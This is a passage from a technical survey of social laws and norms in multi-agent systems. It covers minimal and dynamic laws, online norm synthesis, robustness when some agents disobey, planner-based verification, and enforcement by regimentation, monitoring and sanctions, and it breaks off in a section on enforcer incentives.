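If a robot alone on the grid could reach a goal in *t* time units, a robot sharing the grid under the second law is guaranteed a plan that takes *t* + 2*n* time units, plus an amount that becomes negligible relative to *n* on large grids. For a goal about *n* steps away, the journey takes roughly three times as long as it would alone. Energy use hardly rises for distant goals, because a robot can switch off its engine during the long wait.

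If robots can restart efficiently, the designer can drop the wait, and a journey then takes about *ct* time units, which is 50% longer than on an empty grid when *c* = 1.5. Shoham and Tennenholtz concluded that robots that accelerate quickly and efficiently might be a better investment than an elaborate communication scheme.

Another law covers the case where *m* is proportional to *n*. Robots following it don't need to stop or use sensors, and can reach each goal in 4*n* time units. But a robot with several goals may need several circuits to visit them all, so it has fewer choices when planning.

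### Forbidding no more than necessary

Effective laws can differ greatly in how much they forbid. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, require a useful law to guarantee certain safety goals and to leave each agent a plan for each of its own goals. They call a useful law *minimal* if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. Several minimal laws may exist for the same goals, and a minimal law need not have the fewest prohibitions of any useful law.

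In their example, vehicles move around a ring of stations and must not meet at one. Each vehicle can see two stations ahead and two behind. A law that makes every vehicle move clockwise all the time is useful but leaves no choice. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz replace it with two rules:

- A vehicle may not stand still if the station directly behind it is occupied.
- It may move backwards only if the two stations behind it are free.

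Vehicles may always move forwards, so they can reach any station. If one vehicle is directly behind another, the one in front must move on so that the one behind can advance safely. If they are two stations apart, the one in front may rest but not reverse. The law is minimal because relaxing either rule would allow a collision unless the designer restricted forward movement instead.

The repaired law for the trains is not minimal, because its two bans on entering an occupied tunnel are unnecessary. The law already obliges a train to leave the tunnel when the other is waiting, and in that model one train can safely enter as the other leaves. The other four prohibitions therefore secure the same objective. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz expect smaller laws to be more robust to changes in the environment or in the agents' abilities. But a minimal law can give less protection against disobedience,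 since the two unnecessary bans would prevent a crash if a train illegally stayed in the tunnel.

For a universal objective, a designer can find a minimal law by starting with any effective law, testing each prohibition in turn, and dropping those that are unnecessary. This works because adding prohibitions cannot destroy a universal property, so a prohibition that was needed when more of the others were in force is still needed at the end. For objectives about powers, the procedure can stop too early, because the designer may be able to drop two prohibitions together but neither alone.

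Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proved that deciding whether even one prohibition can be removed is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. This is consistent with the polynomial check for effectiveness because each agent in the ATL framework sees the whole state, whereas in Fitoussi and Tennenholtz's model an agent's plan can depend only on its own state. Lifting a ban on one agent may then leave the other facing behaviour that it cannot observe directly and has to work out by trial. Deciding whether it can still reach its goal means solving a hard planning problem.

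They also found an easy case, in which each of two agents has a fixed plan and the law only has to keep both plans workable. The algorithm starts with no prohibitions and follows agent 2's plan one step at a time, tracking every state agent 1 might be in. It forbids an action of agent 1 only if that action would prevent agent 2 from following its plan. It then repeats the process with the agents' roles swapped. This produces a minimal law in polynomial time.

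A minimal law may require agents to distinguish situations that their sensors cannot tell apart reliably. For example, a law might let drivers on a country road overtake if nothing is coming, but at night, with poor headlamps, a complete ban may be better. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a law *simpler* than another if it requires agents to distinguish fewer kinds of situation. It is also NP-hard to decide whether there is a useful law under which each agent's permitted actions are the same in every state.

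### Norms with a memory

All these laws treat a state the same way each time it occurs. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, call such laws *static* and describe a simple task that static laws cannot handle. A producer can supply one item at a time, and two consumers each keep asking for one. Every request must eventually be met. The system keeps returning to the state in which both consumers are waiting. A static law can forbid the producer to serve the first consumer in that state, forbid it to serve the second, or leave the choice open. In the first two cases one consumer never gets anything, and in the third the producer may serve the same consumer every time.

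The solution is to record whose turn it is as part of the normative system. Huang and colleagues define a *dynamic normative system* as a set of normative states, one of them initial, and two functions. One gives the joint actions forbidden in each combination of system state and normative state. The other updates the normative state as the system changes. Two normative states, "first consumer's turn" and "second consumer's turn", are enough for the consumers. A designer could use the same method to alternate priority between two waiting trains, instead of always favouring the westbound one.

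Synthesis is harder when laws have memory. The problem is NP-complete for static laws but EXPTIME-complete for dynamic ones, so in the worst case the time needed to synthesize a dynamic law grows exponentially with the size of the system and the objective. EXPTIME-complete problems are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, which has not been proven for NP-complete problems. A dynamic law may also need exponentially many normative states.

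A newcomer may also struggle to tell which norms are in force, because it can see only part of the system and not the normative state. Huang and colleagues assume it knows a list of candidates. Deciding whether the newcomer will always identify the right one, however it behaves, takes polynomial time, but deciding whether it has *some* way of finding out is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In one example, the producer serves consumers either in a fixed rotation or in the order in which they asked. A newcomer that waits may see the same sequence in both cases, but if it can cancel its request and ask again, the two sequences can differ.

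### Computing norms while the system runs

The methods above require the designer to know the system's states in advance. Morales (2015) argues in *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems* that designers of open systems lack this knowledge because the population changes and other people write the agents. Agents could develop norms among themselves, but only if they have the necessary abilities. Morales instead proposes an outside observer that watches the agents and issues norms when something goes wrong.

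Morales, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2013), in *Automated Synthesis of Normative Systems*, describe one such observer, an algorithm called IRON. It starts without any norms and repeats the following steps at every tick of the clock:

1. It compares each part of the system with how it looked one tick earlier and searches for conflicts, such as collisions.
2. For each conflict, it creates a norm against an action that preceded it, guided by its experience of similar cases.
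3. It updates two scores for every norm that applied, one for how well the norm works when agents obey it and one for how much harm follows when they don't.
4. It merges successful norms into more general ones, and splits up or deactivates norms that score badly.
5. It announces the current norms to the agents.

Morales and colleagues call the two scores effectiveness and necessity. Effectiveness here is a measured success rate, whereas a social law is either effective or not. At each tick, the new score is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the latest result, where α determines how quickly older results lose weight. In the traffic experiments, a collision after a car obeys a norm counts five times as much as a safe outcome. If ten cars obey a norm and one of them collides, the latest result is 9 / (9 + 5), or about 0.64. For necessity, a violation that leads to a collision counts twice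 as much as a harmless one.

The experiments simulated a junction of two roads on a 19-by-19 grid. Three cars entered at every tick, so cars filled 41% to 48% of the road cells. A norm could refer only to the three cells in front of a car (left, centre and right), each with six possible values. This gave 216 possible norms and 2²¹⁶ sets of norms. A run counted as successful after 10,000 ticks without a collision or a change in the norms. Cars kept breaking norms throughout, so the collision test presumably ignored crashes caused by violations.

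All 100 runs succeeded when cars disregarded the norms in 30% of their decisions. In a typical run, the first collision came at tick 13 and IRON created its last norm at tick 3,215. It had tried 16 norms and reduced them to four. The most important required drivers to stop for a car coming from the left. Another required them to stop behind a car travelling the same way. Breaking this norm rarely caused a collision, so its necessity score was only 0.33, but without it some collisions would have remained.

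Journeys that would take 19 ticks on an empty road took 27 on average under these norms and 46 with traffic lights. But the lights let only one of the four incoming lanes move at a time, so better-designed lights might have shortened the journeys. Morales and colleagues also varied how often cars broke the norms. Every run still succeeded at violation rates of up to 50%, fewer succeeded above that, and none succeeded above 80%.

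A simulation can't prove that norms are effective, however many ticks pass without a collision. Even if the ticks were independent, 10,000 of them without a collision would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a collision rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. Hao and colleagues make this criticism and add that the method can produce ineffective norms that go undetected even in long simulations. IRON also learns from collisions, so some must happen first, which is harmless in a simulation but would be unacceptable on a real road.

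Having few norms does not guarantee agents much freedom, since "give way to every approaching car" is a single norm but forbids as much as several specific ones. Morales's thesis therefore includes a later version of the algorithm, LION, designed to preserve the agents' freedom as well. The thesis also applies the approach to an online community, where users' complaints about content take the place of collisions and a norm appears once enough users agree it is needed. Morales and Wooldridge (2017) used an evolutionary algorithm to find traffic norms that are rational for the agents to obey. *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* deals with several system objectives at once, and its method avoids applying two norms together if they would block each other, like the pair at the junction.

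### Verifying the program of an organisation

Even an effective set of norms needs software to apply it, and that software can contain mistakes. *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues, 2009) presents a programming language for the organisation that surrounds the agents. The organisation only observes and controls the agents' actions, so it needs no information about how they work inside.

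A program in this language contains the initial facts, the effects of each action and three kinds of rule. In a railway example, a counts-as rule makes it a violation to be on the platform without a ticket. A sanction rule imposes a 25-euro fine for that violation. A regimentation rule, which makes a violation impossible, stops a passenger from boarding without a ticket. After each action, the system updates the facts, cancels the action if a regimentation rule forbids the result, and otherwise records violations and imposes sanctions.

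Aştefănoaei and colleagues translated the program into Maude, a language with a built-in model checker, and added a passenger who enters the platform and tries to board without buying a ticket. They first left out the regimentation rule and checked whether everyone on the train always has a ticket. The model checker found a counterexample in which the passenger boards without one. With the rule in place, the property held, but the passenger was left on the platform with no available action. As with the trains that never move, anyone who wants passengers to travel has to require that separately.

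They also checked that a passenger without a ticket eventually pays the fine, and the check succeeded. But the formula they print has no "always" in front of it, so it applies only to the initial state, in which the passenger has not yet reached the platform. It is therefore vacuously true, and would be even without the sanction rule. With "always" added, the property still holds in this example, because the fine follows in the same step as the violation.

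The order in which a program applies its rules can also matter. Suppose a driver runs a red light and the system deducts a fine that overdraws the driver's bank account, which breaks the bank's rule against overdrafts. A system that applies its rules only once after each action misses this second violation. Applying them repeatedly solves the problem, but some badly written rules would trigger one another forever. If monitoring and sanctions run separately from the agents' actions, as when a speed camera's fines arrive weeks later, the proof must also assume that the system eventually applies every rule that is due.

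Aştefănoaei and colleagues checked one program with one passenger. If that passenger had planned to buy a ticket, the ticket property would have held even without the regimentation rule. A successful check with known agents therefore does not show that the rules would stop other agents from violating the property.

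## Does the property survive when some agents disobey?

All the results so far about effective laws assume that every agent obeys, but in a large system some won't. An agent may miss the message that announces a rule or gain by breaking it, and a computer virus will ignore it. Designers can try to make obedience worthwhile or punish violations, but some objectives leave certain agents with a reason to disobey, and violations can be hard to detect. *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, by Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, therefore studies how much disobedience a law can withstand.

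### Whose obedience matters?

One way to model disobedience is to implement the law only for the agents who obey it. In this model, agents act one at a time, so each transition belongs to one agent, and a law η is a set of forbidden transitions. If only the members of a group C obey, the designer deletes only the forbidden transitions that belong to them, a set written η↾C.

A group C is *sufficient* if the objective φ holds whenever all its members obey, whoever else does. In symbols, with K for the system:

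for every group C′ that contains C, K † (η↾C′) ⊨ φ

A group C is *necessary* if the objective never holds unless all its members obey:

for every group C′, if K † (η↾C′) ⊨ φ, then C′ contains C

Ågotnes and colleagues illustrate this with four people at a conference who share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Person a needs the printer and a PC, b the printer and a scanner, c a scanner and a PC, and d only a scanner. They take turns to pick up or return equipment. The law requires anyone who holds everything they need to return it all on their next turn. The objective is for each person to have everything they need again and again.

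Both a and b are necessary, because either could keep the printer forever. Together they are not sufficient, because c and d could keep both scanners and leave b without one. If c or d also obeys, one scanner stays in circulation, so {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are both sufficient.

For universal objectives, one check with only the group obeying is enough to test whether that group is sufficient, because these objectives survive any further deletion of transitions. The check takes polynomial time. For objectives that require something to remain possible, one check can give the wrong answer. For example, "b may be left without the equipment for ever" is true if only b obeys, but false if a, b and c all do. The designer may then have to check every larger group, and 20 further agents can obey or disobey in about a million combinations.

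Deciding sufficiency is therefore *co-NP-complete* in general, which means the opposite question, whether the objective fails for some group containing C, is NP-complete. In the proof, each variable of a logical formula is matched with its own agent and is true if that agent disobeys. The objective holds under every pattern of disobedience exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables.

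Deciding whether an agent is necessary is also co-NP-complete in general. For a universal objective it is easy and takes one check per agent, because an agent is necessary exactly when the objective fails if all the other agents obey but that one does not.

A designer may also know in advance which agents are reliable, such as the company's own robots, and ask whether any law would achieve the goal as long as those agents obey it, whether or not the others do. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so under standard assumptions it is harder than finding a law that works when everyone obeys, which is NP-complete. Even checking a single candidate law is hard, because the law must work for every group of obedient agents that includes the reliable ones.

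### How many agents must obey?

A designer often cannot tell which agents will disobey but has some idea of how many will. Ågotnes and colleagues call a law *k-sufficient* if the objective holds whenever at least *k* agents obey, whoever they are. It is *k-necessary* if the objective never holds with fewer than *k* obedient agents, and *k-robust* if it is both. The *resilience* of a law is the largest number of agents, whoever they are, who can disobey while the objective still holds.

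At the conference, at least three people must obey, but not every group of three is enough, so the law is 3-necessary but only 4-sufficient, and its resilience is 0. If agent a goes home, nobody competes with agent b for the printer, so any two of the remaining three are enough and the resilience rises to 1. If all four stay but each needs only a PC, the resilience is 2, because two people can disobey by keeping a PC each and the other two can still share the third PC.

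Deciding whether a law is *k*-sufficient, *k*-necessary or *k*-robust is co-NP-complete. Universal objectives help less here than they did for a named group. They let the designer ignore groups larger than *k*, but 40 agents still form about 138 billion groups of 20.

### Robustness of the train laws

In van der Hoek and colleagues' example, two trains move at the same time, and the property to protect is that they never crash. The definitions still apply if the designer deletes only the forbidden actions of obedient trains.

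β1 bans entering an occupied tunnel and makes the eastbound train give way when both are waiting. If only the eastbound train obeys, it can enter an empty tunnel and stop there, and the westbound train can then drive into it. If only the westbound train obeys, both may enter from the entrance at once. Neither train's obedience is sufficient, so β1 is 2-robust and has a resilience of 0.

A designer could instead forbid the eastbound train to enter the tunnel. The westbound train then needs no rules, because the eastbound train's obedience is enough to prevent a crash. But the eastbound train can never complete its circuit, so the law fails the fuller objective O3, which requires that each train be able to do so. The resilience is still 0, because the one disobedient train might be the eastbound one. Resilience therefore doesn't distinguish this law, which depends on one train's obedience,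 from β1, which depends on both trains obeying.

The eastbound train does not have to give up its passage, however. Its compliance with the repaired version of β3, which has six prohibitions, is already sufficient to prevent a crash, whatever the westbound train does. An eastbound train that obeys this law never enters the tunnel while the westbound train is waiting or inside, and never stays in the tunnel once the westbound train is waiting.

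The version with four prohibitions lacks the two bans on entering an occupied tunnel. An obedient eastbound train may run into a westbound one that illegally stays in the tunnel, so both trains must again obey to prevent a collision. As Ågotnes and colleagues point out, every agent that a minimal law restricts is necessary for the law's objective. Otherwise the designer could have dropped that agent's prohibitions.

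A stricter law makes either train's obedience sufficient:

- When both trains are away, the eastbound one must set off and the westbound one must stay.
- When one is waiting and the other is away, the waiting train must enter.
- When one is waiting and the other is in the tunnel, the waiting train must stay and the other must leave.
- When both are waiting, neither may move.

If both trains obey, they never wait at the same time, so the last rule does not hold them up and O3 is satisfied. The law is 1-robust and has a resilience of 1, but it requires ten prohibitions.

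| Law | Obedience that rules out a crash | Main cost to the trains |
|---|---|---|
| β1 | both trains | One train may block the other for ever. |
| Eastbound train barred from the tunnel | the eastbound train | The eastbound train never gets through. |
| Repaired law, four prohibitions | both trains | Trains may not stay in the tunnel while the other waits. |
| Repaired law, six prohibitions | the eastbound train | In addition, no train may enter as the other leaves. |
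| Stricter law, ten prohibitions | either train | Trains often cannot choose when to set off or enter. |

In these examples, making the law more robust restricts the trains' freedom, though it does not always prevent their passage. Passage is less robust than safety. Suppose the westbound train breaks the stricter law once by setting off at the same time as the eastbound one. Both are then waiting, and if they obey from then on, they wait for ever. Relaxing the last rule would bring back the danger, because a train that moves while both are waiting relies on the other to stay still.

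### A logic of norm compliance

Sometimes success depends on which combinations of agents obey, rather than on a fixed group or a number of them. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a plant that will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. They express such conditions in *Norm Compliance CTL*, which extends CTL, a standard branching-time logic, with statements about who obeys.

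The additions use a *coalition predicate* P, a condition on groups of agents. The basic predicates require a group to contain certain agents, to lie within a certain set, or to have at least *n* members. More complex predicates combine these with "not", "and" and "or". The formula ⟨P⟩φ means that, for at least one group satisfying P, φ holds when everyone in the group obeys and nobody else does. [P]φ means that this is true of every group satisfying P.

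| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [contains C]φ | C is sufficient. |
| [does not contain C]¬φ | C is necessary. |
| [at least *k* members]φ | The law is *k*-sufficient. |
| [P]φ ∧ [not P]¬φ | φ holds exactly when the obedient agents satisfy P. |

The last formula gives the third notion of robustness, in which P is a complete description of who must obey. For the trains' safety, P is "contains both trains" under β1, "contains the eastbound train" under the law that bars it from the tunnel, and "has at least one member" under the stricter law. A suitable P always exists because a designer can list every group whose obedience is enough, but the list may grow exponentially with the number of agents. Checking a proposed P is again co-NP-complete.

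The logic can also describe obedience that spreads over time, as in "φ is guaranteed if C obeys from the start and D joins in after three steps". It cannot describe agents who stop obeying, because in this logic a group that starts obeying never stops. A train that keeps the rules for a month and then breaks one therefore counts as disobedient from the start.

The logic also does not cover how agents should act on their expectations of one another. *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems* (Knobbout and Dastani, 2012) extends ATL to cover this. The extended logic can express that an agent has an obedient strategy for reaching a goal if the others obey, or if they disobey.

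In one example, two trains are at opposite ends of a tunnel, and each can wait or go. One norm forbids both to go at once, and another forbids the second train to wait. Without any assumption about the second train, the first cannot guarantee that both get through. If the second train always obeys its own norm, the first can wait and let it pass. If the second always disobeys that norm, the first can safely go ahead. The danger here comes from not knowing what the second train will do, rather than from consistent disobedience. Checking formulas that express such guarantees takes time polynomial in the number of transitions, the size of the norms and the length of the formula.

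### Why counting violators can mislead

Counting disobedient agents does not distinguish an agent that keeps the only printer from one that keeps one of two scanners, or an agent that disobeys once from one that disobeys constantly. A logic by Tim French and two colleagues counts violations instead of violators, but it does not distinguish serious violations from trivial ones.

Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, in *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, rank violations by severity. In their example, a drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat guard a restricted area of sea under five norms:

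1. The drone must monitor the area.
2. If the drone does not monitor it, the helicopter must.
3. If an unauthorised vessel enters, one of the three must intercept it.
4. If none of them intercepts it, one must report it.
5. The drone must not reveal its location.

Suppose a vessel enters while the drone is monitoring. If the guards report the vessel but do not intercept it, they break only norm 3. If the drone intercepts it while the helicopter takes over the monitoring, they break norms 1 and 5, because intercepting reveals the drone's location. Ranked by the number of norms broken, reporting is better than intercepting, although the main purpose of the operation is to stop intruders.

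Gasparini and colleagues let the designer state which violations are worse than others. Here, breaking norm 3 or 4 is worse than breaking norm 2, which is worse than breaking norm 1 or 5. Situation A is preferable to situation B if A satisfies a norm that B violates, and breaking that norm is worse than breaking any norm violated only in A. An algorithm sorts the situations into levels, starting with full compliance at level 1. Taking severity into account drops the report from level 2 to level 6 of 15, while the interception stays at level 3.

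A model checker can use the levels to test whether a property holds, or whether a plan is feasible, when violations stay below a chosen severity. For example, a designer could check whether the guards can intercept four vessels without ever leaving the area unmonitored.

The designer ranks violations instead of giving each a numerical penalty, because adding up penalties can produce absurd comparisons. If a robbery typically carries a six-month prison sentence and a murder 25 years, it does not follow that one murder is equivalent to 50 robberies. A ranking also allows some violations to remain incomparable.

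It still ranks norms one at a time, and Gasparini and colleagues acknowledge that violations can be worse in combination. For example, under the repaired train law with six prohibitions, when the westbound train is in the tunnel and the eastbound one is waiting, the first must leave and the second must stay. The trains crash if both disobey. If only the westbound train disobeys, it delays the other, and if only the eastbound train disobeys, it enters safely as the other leaves.

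### Testing laws with a planner

Obedient agents can also keep one another from reaching their goals, for example when each waits for the other to move. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, call a law robust if it prevents this. In their model, all agents obey the law, but each plans as if it were alone.

In STRIPS, a standard language for planning problems, a state is a set of facts. An action has preconditions, which must be true before an agent can perform it, and it adds some facts and deletes others. A social law changes the problem, for instance by removing actions or adding preconditions. It can also mark a precondition as one to wait for, such as a green light, so that the agent pauses instead of failing. An imaginary adversarial scheduler chooses which agent acts next, with the aim of causing failures.

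Karpas and colleagues define two kinds of robustness:

- *Rational robustness* means that if every agent follows a plan that would achieve its own goal alone, all the goals are achieved in whatever order the agents act.
- *Adversarial robustness* means that each agent still achieves its goal when the others give up theirs and try only to obstruct it, using legal actions.

Adversarial robustness is a stronger requirement than rational robustness. To test it for one agent, the method merges all the others into a single opponent whose goal is always satisfied, and then checks rational robustness. A designer could test disobedience the same way by letting the opponent take actions that the law forbids.

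The method turns the search for a failure into an ordinary planning problem. For *n* agents, it makes *n* + 1 copies of the facts: a private copy for each agent, in which only that agent's actions take effect, and a shared copy in which all the agents act together. A planner, a program that searches for sequences of actions, looks for individual plans that succeed in the private copies but lead to a failed action, a missed goal or a deadlock in the shared one. Any solution is a counterexample to the law. If each agent can reach its goal alone and the planner proves that no solution exists, the law is rationally robust.

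Karpas and colleagues used this to design a law for a crossroads with four entrances, where every car is going straight on. The planner found a collision when there was no law. When they made cars wait until the space ahead was clear, it found a deadlock. They then made cars also give way to the right, and it found another deadlock, in which four cars arrive together and each waits for the car on its right. In the final law, only cars from the north and south give way, and no car enters a blocked junction. The planner confirmed that this law was robust. Each run took a fraction of a second.

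They also tried the method on 66 larger problems from a planning competition, such as moving packages by truck, and the planner solved 63 within the limit of five minutes each. These problems had not been designed with robust laws, so the results mainly show how fast a planner can find conflicts. *Towards a Unified View of Social Laws with Instantaneous Actions* (Tuisov, Mishlyakov and colleagues, 2025) found that proving there are none takes longer, using a more general version of the method that also handles quantities such as fuel. On air-travel problems without numerical quantities, this version found conflicts in 20 cases without a law, typically in about 15 seconds. With a robust law, it completed 10 proofs, typically in about four and a half minutes.

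The 2017 method assumes that agents follow plans fixed in advance. *Automated verification of social law robustness for reactive agents* (Tuisov and Karpas, 2020) addresses agents that react to events. *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) automates the search for robust laws, using information from failed checks to guide it. The 2025 paper describes its more general treatment of preconditions as a first step towards connecting this work with the logic of norm compliance.

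### What could happen and what is likely

A resilience of 0 means that some agent can defeat the property by disobeying, even if that agent has never broken a rule. Suppose one law depends entirely on a signalling agent that obeys with probability 0.999. This law has a resilience of 0 but guarantees the property with probability 0.999. Another law needs at least two of three agents to obey, and each obeys independently with probability 0.9. It has a resilience of 1 but guarantees the property with probability only 0.972.

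These figures may underestimate how often the property survives, because disobedience can be harmless. But agents may not disobey independently. If the three agents run the same faulty software, they may all break the rules at once, and a resilience of 1 then doesn't protect the property.

Gasparini and colleagues point out that their model checker, PRISM, can calculate probabilities. They gave all transitions the same probability, but with realistic probabilities for violations, PRISM could compute how likely an undesired outcome is. Such probabilities are hard to obtain in an open system, where newcomers have no record. They are also a poor guide to deliberate sabotage. A saboteur can obey for years and then choose the one moment when a violation causes a crash, so the right approach to such an agent is to plan for the worst case.

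## How are norms enforced, and will self-interested agents obey them?

How many agents disobey a norm depends partly on how the system enforces it. *Regimentation* makes violating the norm impossible, as when a metro barrier opens only for passengers with a ticket. The metro could instead let everyone board and have an inspector check some passengers and fine those without a ticket. The fine is a *sanction*, a penalty that an agent receives after someone detects its violation.

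In the volume edited by Andrighetto and colleagues, Balke and her co-authors give a similar example of a fenced railway platform with a door that opens only for a valid ticket. The door turns the ticket requirement from a soft constraint into a hard one, whereas using an inspector leaves it soft.

### Barriers and inspectors

In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre describe both regimentation and the use of sanctions and rewards as changes to a game. Suppose an agent can choose a legal action with a payoff of 0 or a forbidden one with a payoff of 1. Regimentation removes the forbidden action. Sanctions and rewards leave both actions available but change the payoffs, for example to 1 for the legal action and 0 for the forbidden one. The agent can still break the norm, but it would get a lower payoff than by obeying.

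In their formal model, van der Hoek and colleagues also implement a social law by deleting forbidden actions. If a designer can regiment every prohibition in an effective law, the proof that the global property holds no longer depends on agents obeying it.

However, regimentation makes a system less flexible, and designers can't foresee every case. An inspector can let through a doctor running to help a collapsed passenger, but a barrier can't. Grossi and colleagues also consider a norm against throwing a six with a die. An agent can't know what it will throw, so the only way to block sixes in advance is to prevent all throws. They propose *retarded preconditions*, which the system checks after the action. The agent may throw, and the system undoes the throw if it is a six. Databases work this way when they reverse an update that conflicts with another one. The method only works for reversible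 actions, so it could not prevent a train collision.

Prohibitions are easier to regiment than obligations to act, because the system only has to block one action, whereas forcing an action would mean removing every alternative, including doing nothing. The β3 law removed that last alternative in the model by forbidding trains to idle in the tunnel, but no barrier can make a broken-down train move. Grossi and colleagues mention the duty to return library books within two weeks, which a library cannot physically make a borrower do.

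Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by making the duty a condition for something the agent wants. The metro barrier stops people from boarding without a ticket, though they can still choose not to buy one. A shop can refuse to send goods until the customer has paid. The system can also act in the agent's place, for instance by taking a payment from a deposit. These methods work only if the system controls something the agent values. Borrowers who already have the book they wanted may not care about losing the right to borrow another, and in that case the library needs a sanction they do care about.

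### From observation to sanction

An *electronic institution* is a software environment through which agents must interact, such as an auction house for trading programs. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum argue in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* that such institutions are viable only if their norms actually affect the agents. AMELI, a platform for running such institutions, achieves this by regimentation. According to the paper, agents on the platform can execute only the actions that the institution's rules allow. In an auction, a bid made out of turn would never reach the auctioneer. But the software controls only what passes through it, so it could not stop two bidders from agreeing elsewhere to keep the price low.

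Where regimentation is impossible, the institution has to detect violations and respond to them. In *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, Fornara and Colombetti consider sanctions crucial in open systems because autonomous agents may not comply.

In the railway program of Aştefănoaei and colleagues, the fine for being on the platform without a ticket depends only on observable facts, so the program fines someone who forgot to buy a ticket just as it fines someone who meant to cheat.

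Whether the system records a violation also depends on when it checks. Suppose a shopper takes a product from a supermarket without paying and later brings it back. If the system applies its counts-as rules after every action, it records the theft, even if the sanction comes much later. If the monitor runs independently of the agents, the shopper may return the product before the next check, in which case the violation goes unrecorded. Requiring the system to apply every rule that remains applicable does not help, because the rule against theft stops applying once the product is back. Regimentation avoids this problem in Aştefănoaei and colleagues' language because the program tests every action before allowing it.

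The railway program imposes fines automatically. In other systems, agents do this work. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, build on a model that divides it into five roles:

- The *detector* notices actions that the norms regulate.
- The *evaluator* decides whether an action breaks a norm and chooses a sanction, taking past cases into account.
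- The *executor* applies the sanction.
- The *controller* watches whether the sanction has worked.
- The *legislator* revises the norms and sanctions in the light of the record.

In one example, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. Alice misses the deadline, and after a check confirms that it is not dealing with an emergency, a rule sets a fine of 20. A surcharge multiplies the fine by ten, and a second norm gives another agent, Bob, two seconds to apply it. If Bob fails to do so, a further rule orders Bob's removal from the system.

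A single central observer can monitor norms, or several monitors can share what they observe. *Monitoring norms*, by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, surveys both arrangements and adds that some monitors observe states, while others observe actions or behaviour over time. What a monitor observes affects whom the system can sanction. A monitor that observes only states can detect that two robots have collided, but not necessarily which of them moved illegally.

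### When the monitor cannot see the violation

A monitor can check a norm reliably only if it can distinguish every history that breaks the norm from every history that obeys it. Dastani and colleagues distinguish monitors that make mistakes, like a ticket inspector who misreads a date, from monitors that are accurate but observe only part of what happens, like an inspector who never visits the last carriage.

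Suppose a road has a speed limit of 100 km/h, and cameras record only when each car enters and leaves a 10-kilometre stretch. A car that covers the first half at 130 km/h and the second at 80 takes just over six minutes. The cameras cannot distinguish it from a car that travels at a steady 99 km/h.

The authorities could install more cameras or enforce a norm that the existing ones can check, such as "No car may cover the stretch in less than six minutes." Any car that breaks this norm must have exceeded the speed limit somewhere, so enforcing it never penalizes an innocent driver. But it misses a car that speeds and then slows down enough to take six minutes or more. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) showed how to compute a replacement norm that a given monitor can check perfectly and that misses as few violations as possible.

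Other replacements produce errors in both directions. For example, a haulage company cannot observe whether its drivers are tired, so it may limit their driving hours instead. A well-rested driver can exceed the limit, and an exhausted one can stay within it.

A designer who replaces a norm also has to check whether the new norm is effective. Cars that all obey the six-minute norm can still pass a school at 130 km/h. If the global property is that no car passes the school at more than 100 km/h, a proof based on the original speed limit does not apply to the six-minute norm that the cameras enforce.

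### When does obeying pay?

Suppose an agent gains *g* by breaking a norm, and the system detects the violation with probability *p* and then imposes a sanction *s*. On average, a violation brings the agent *g* − *ps* more than obedience. A self-interested agent that cares only about its average payoff therefore has no reason to break the norm if

*ps* ≥ *g*

If an agent gains 10 by violating a norm and the detection rate is 0.25, the sanction must be at least 10 / 0.25 = 40 to cancel the expected profit. With a sanction of 30, the expected penalty is 7.5, so the violator gains 2.5 on average. Doubling the detection rate to 0.5 would halve the necessary sanction to 20, so a designer can choose between more inspectors and higher fines. This approach to deterrence owes much to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. Yan and colleagues mention that Fagundes and co-authors designed software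 agents that make the same calculation before deciding whether to obey.

The monitor may sometimes accuse obedient agents. If an obedient agent is sanctioned with probability *q*, it loses *qs* on average, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*s* ≥ *g*. With *q* = 0.05 in the example, the sanction has to rise from 40 to 50. If the monitor accuses obedient and disobedient agents equally often, no sanction is high enough. This explains a warning by Grossi and colleagues that norms lose their power to motivate agents if the system sanctions without reason.

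They also warn against sanctions that are too high, because an agent that has already broken a norm may have no reason to stop. The store of 12 units shared by three users shows how this can happen. Under a quota of two units each, 6 units remain, each worth 2 to a user who takes it illegally. At a detection rate of 0.25, a fine of 8 is just enough to deter a user from taking one extra unit. But if each offender is fined 8 regardless of how much they take, a user who takes all 6 units gains 12 and expects to pay only 2. A fine of 8 per unit removes this incentive. A flat fine of 48 would also deter users from taking all 6, but anyone who had already taken one would have nothing more to lose by taking the rest.

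Agents usually differ in how much they gain from a violation. At a detection rate of 0.25, a sanction of 40 deters agents who gain up to 10, but those who gain more may still break the norm. If 5 agents out of 100 gain more than 10, the designer should check whether the property still holds if those 5 break the norm.

### Who makes the enforcers do their job?

Fines and inspections also need an enforcer, which has interests of its own. Grossi and colleagues add this enforcer to their game. The first agent obeys or violates a norm, and the enforcer then rewards or punishes it. The enforcer's duty is to reward obedience and punish violations. In the table, the first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the enforcer's.

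| | Enforcer does the opposite of its duty | Enforcer does its duty |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent violates** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent obeys** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

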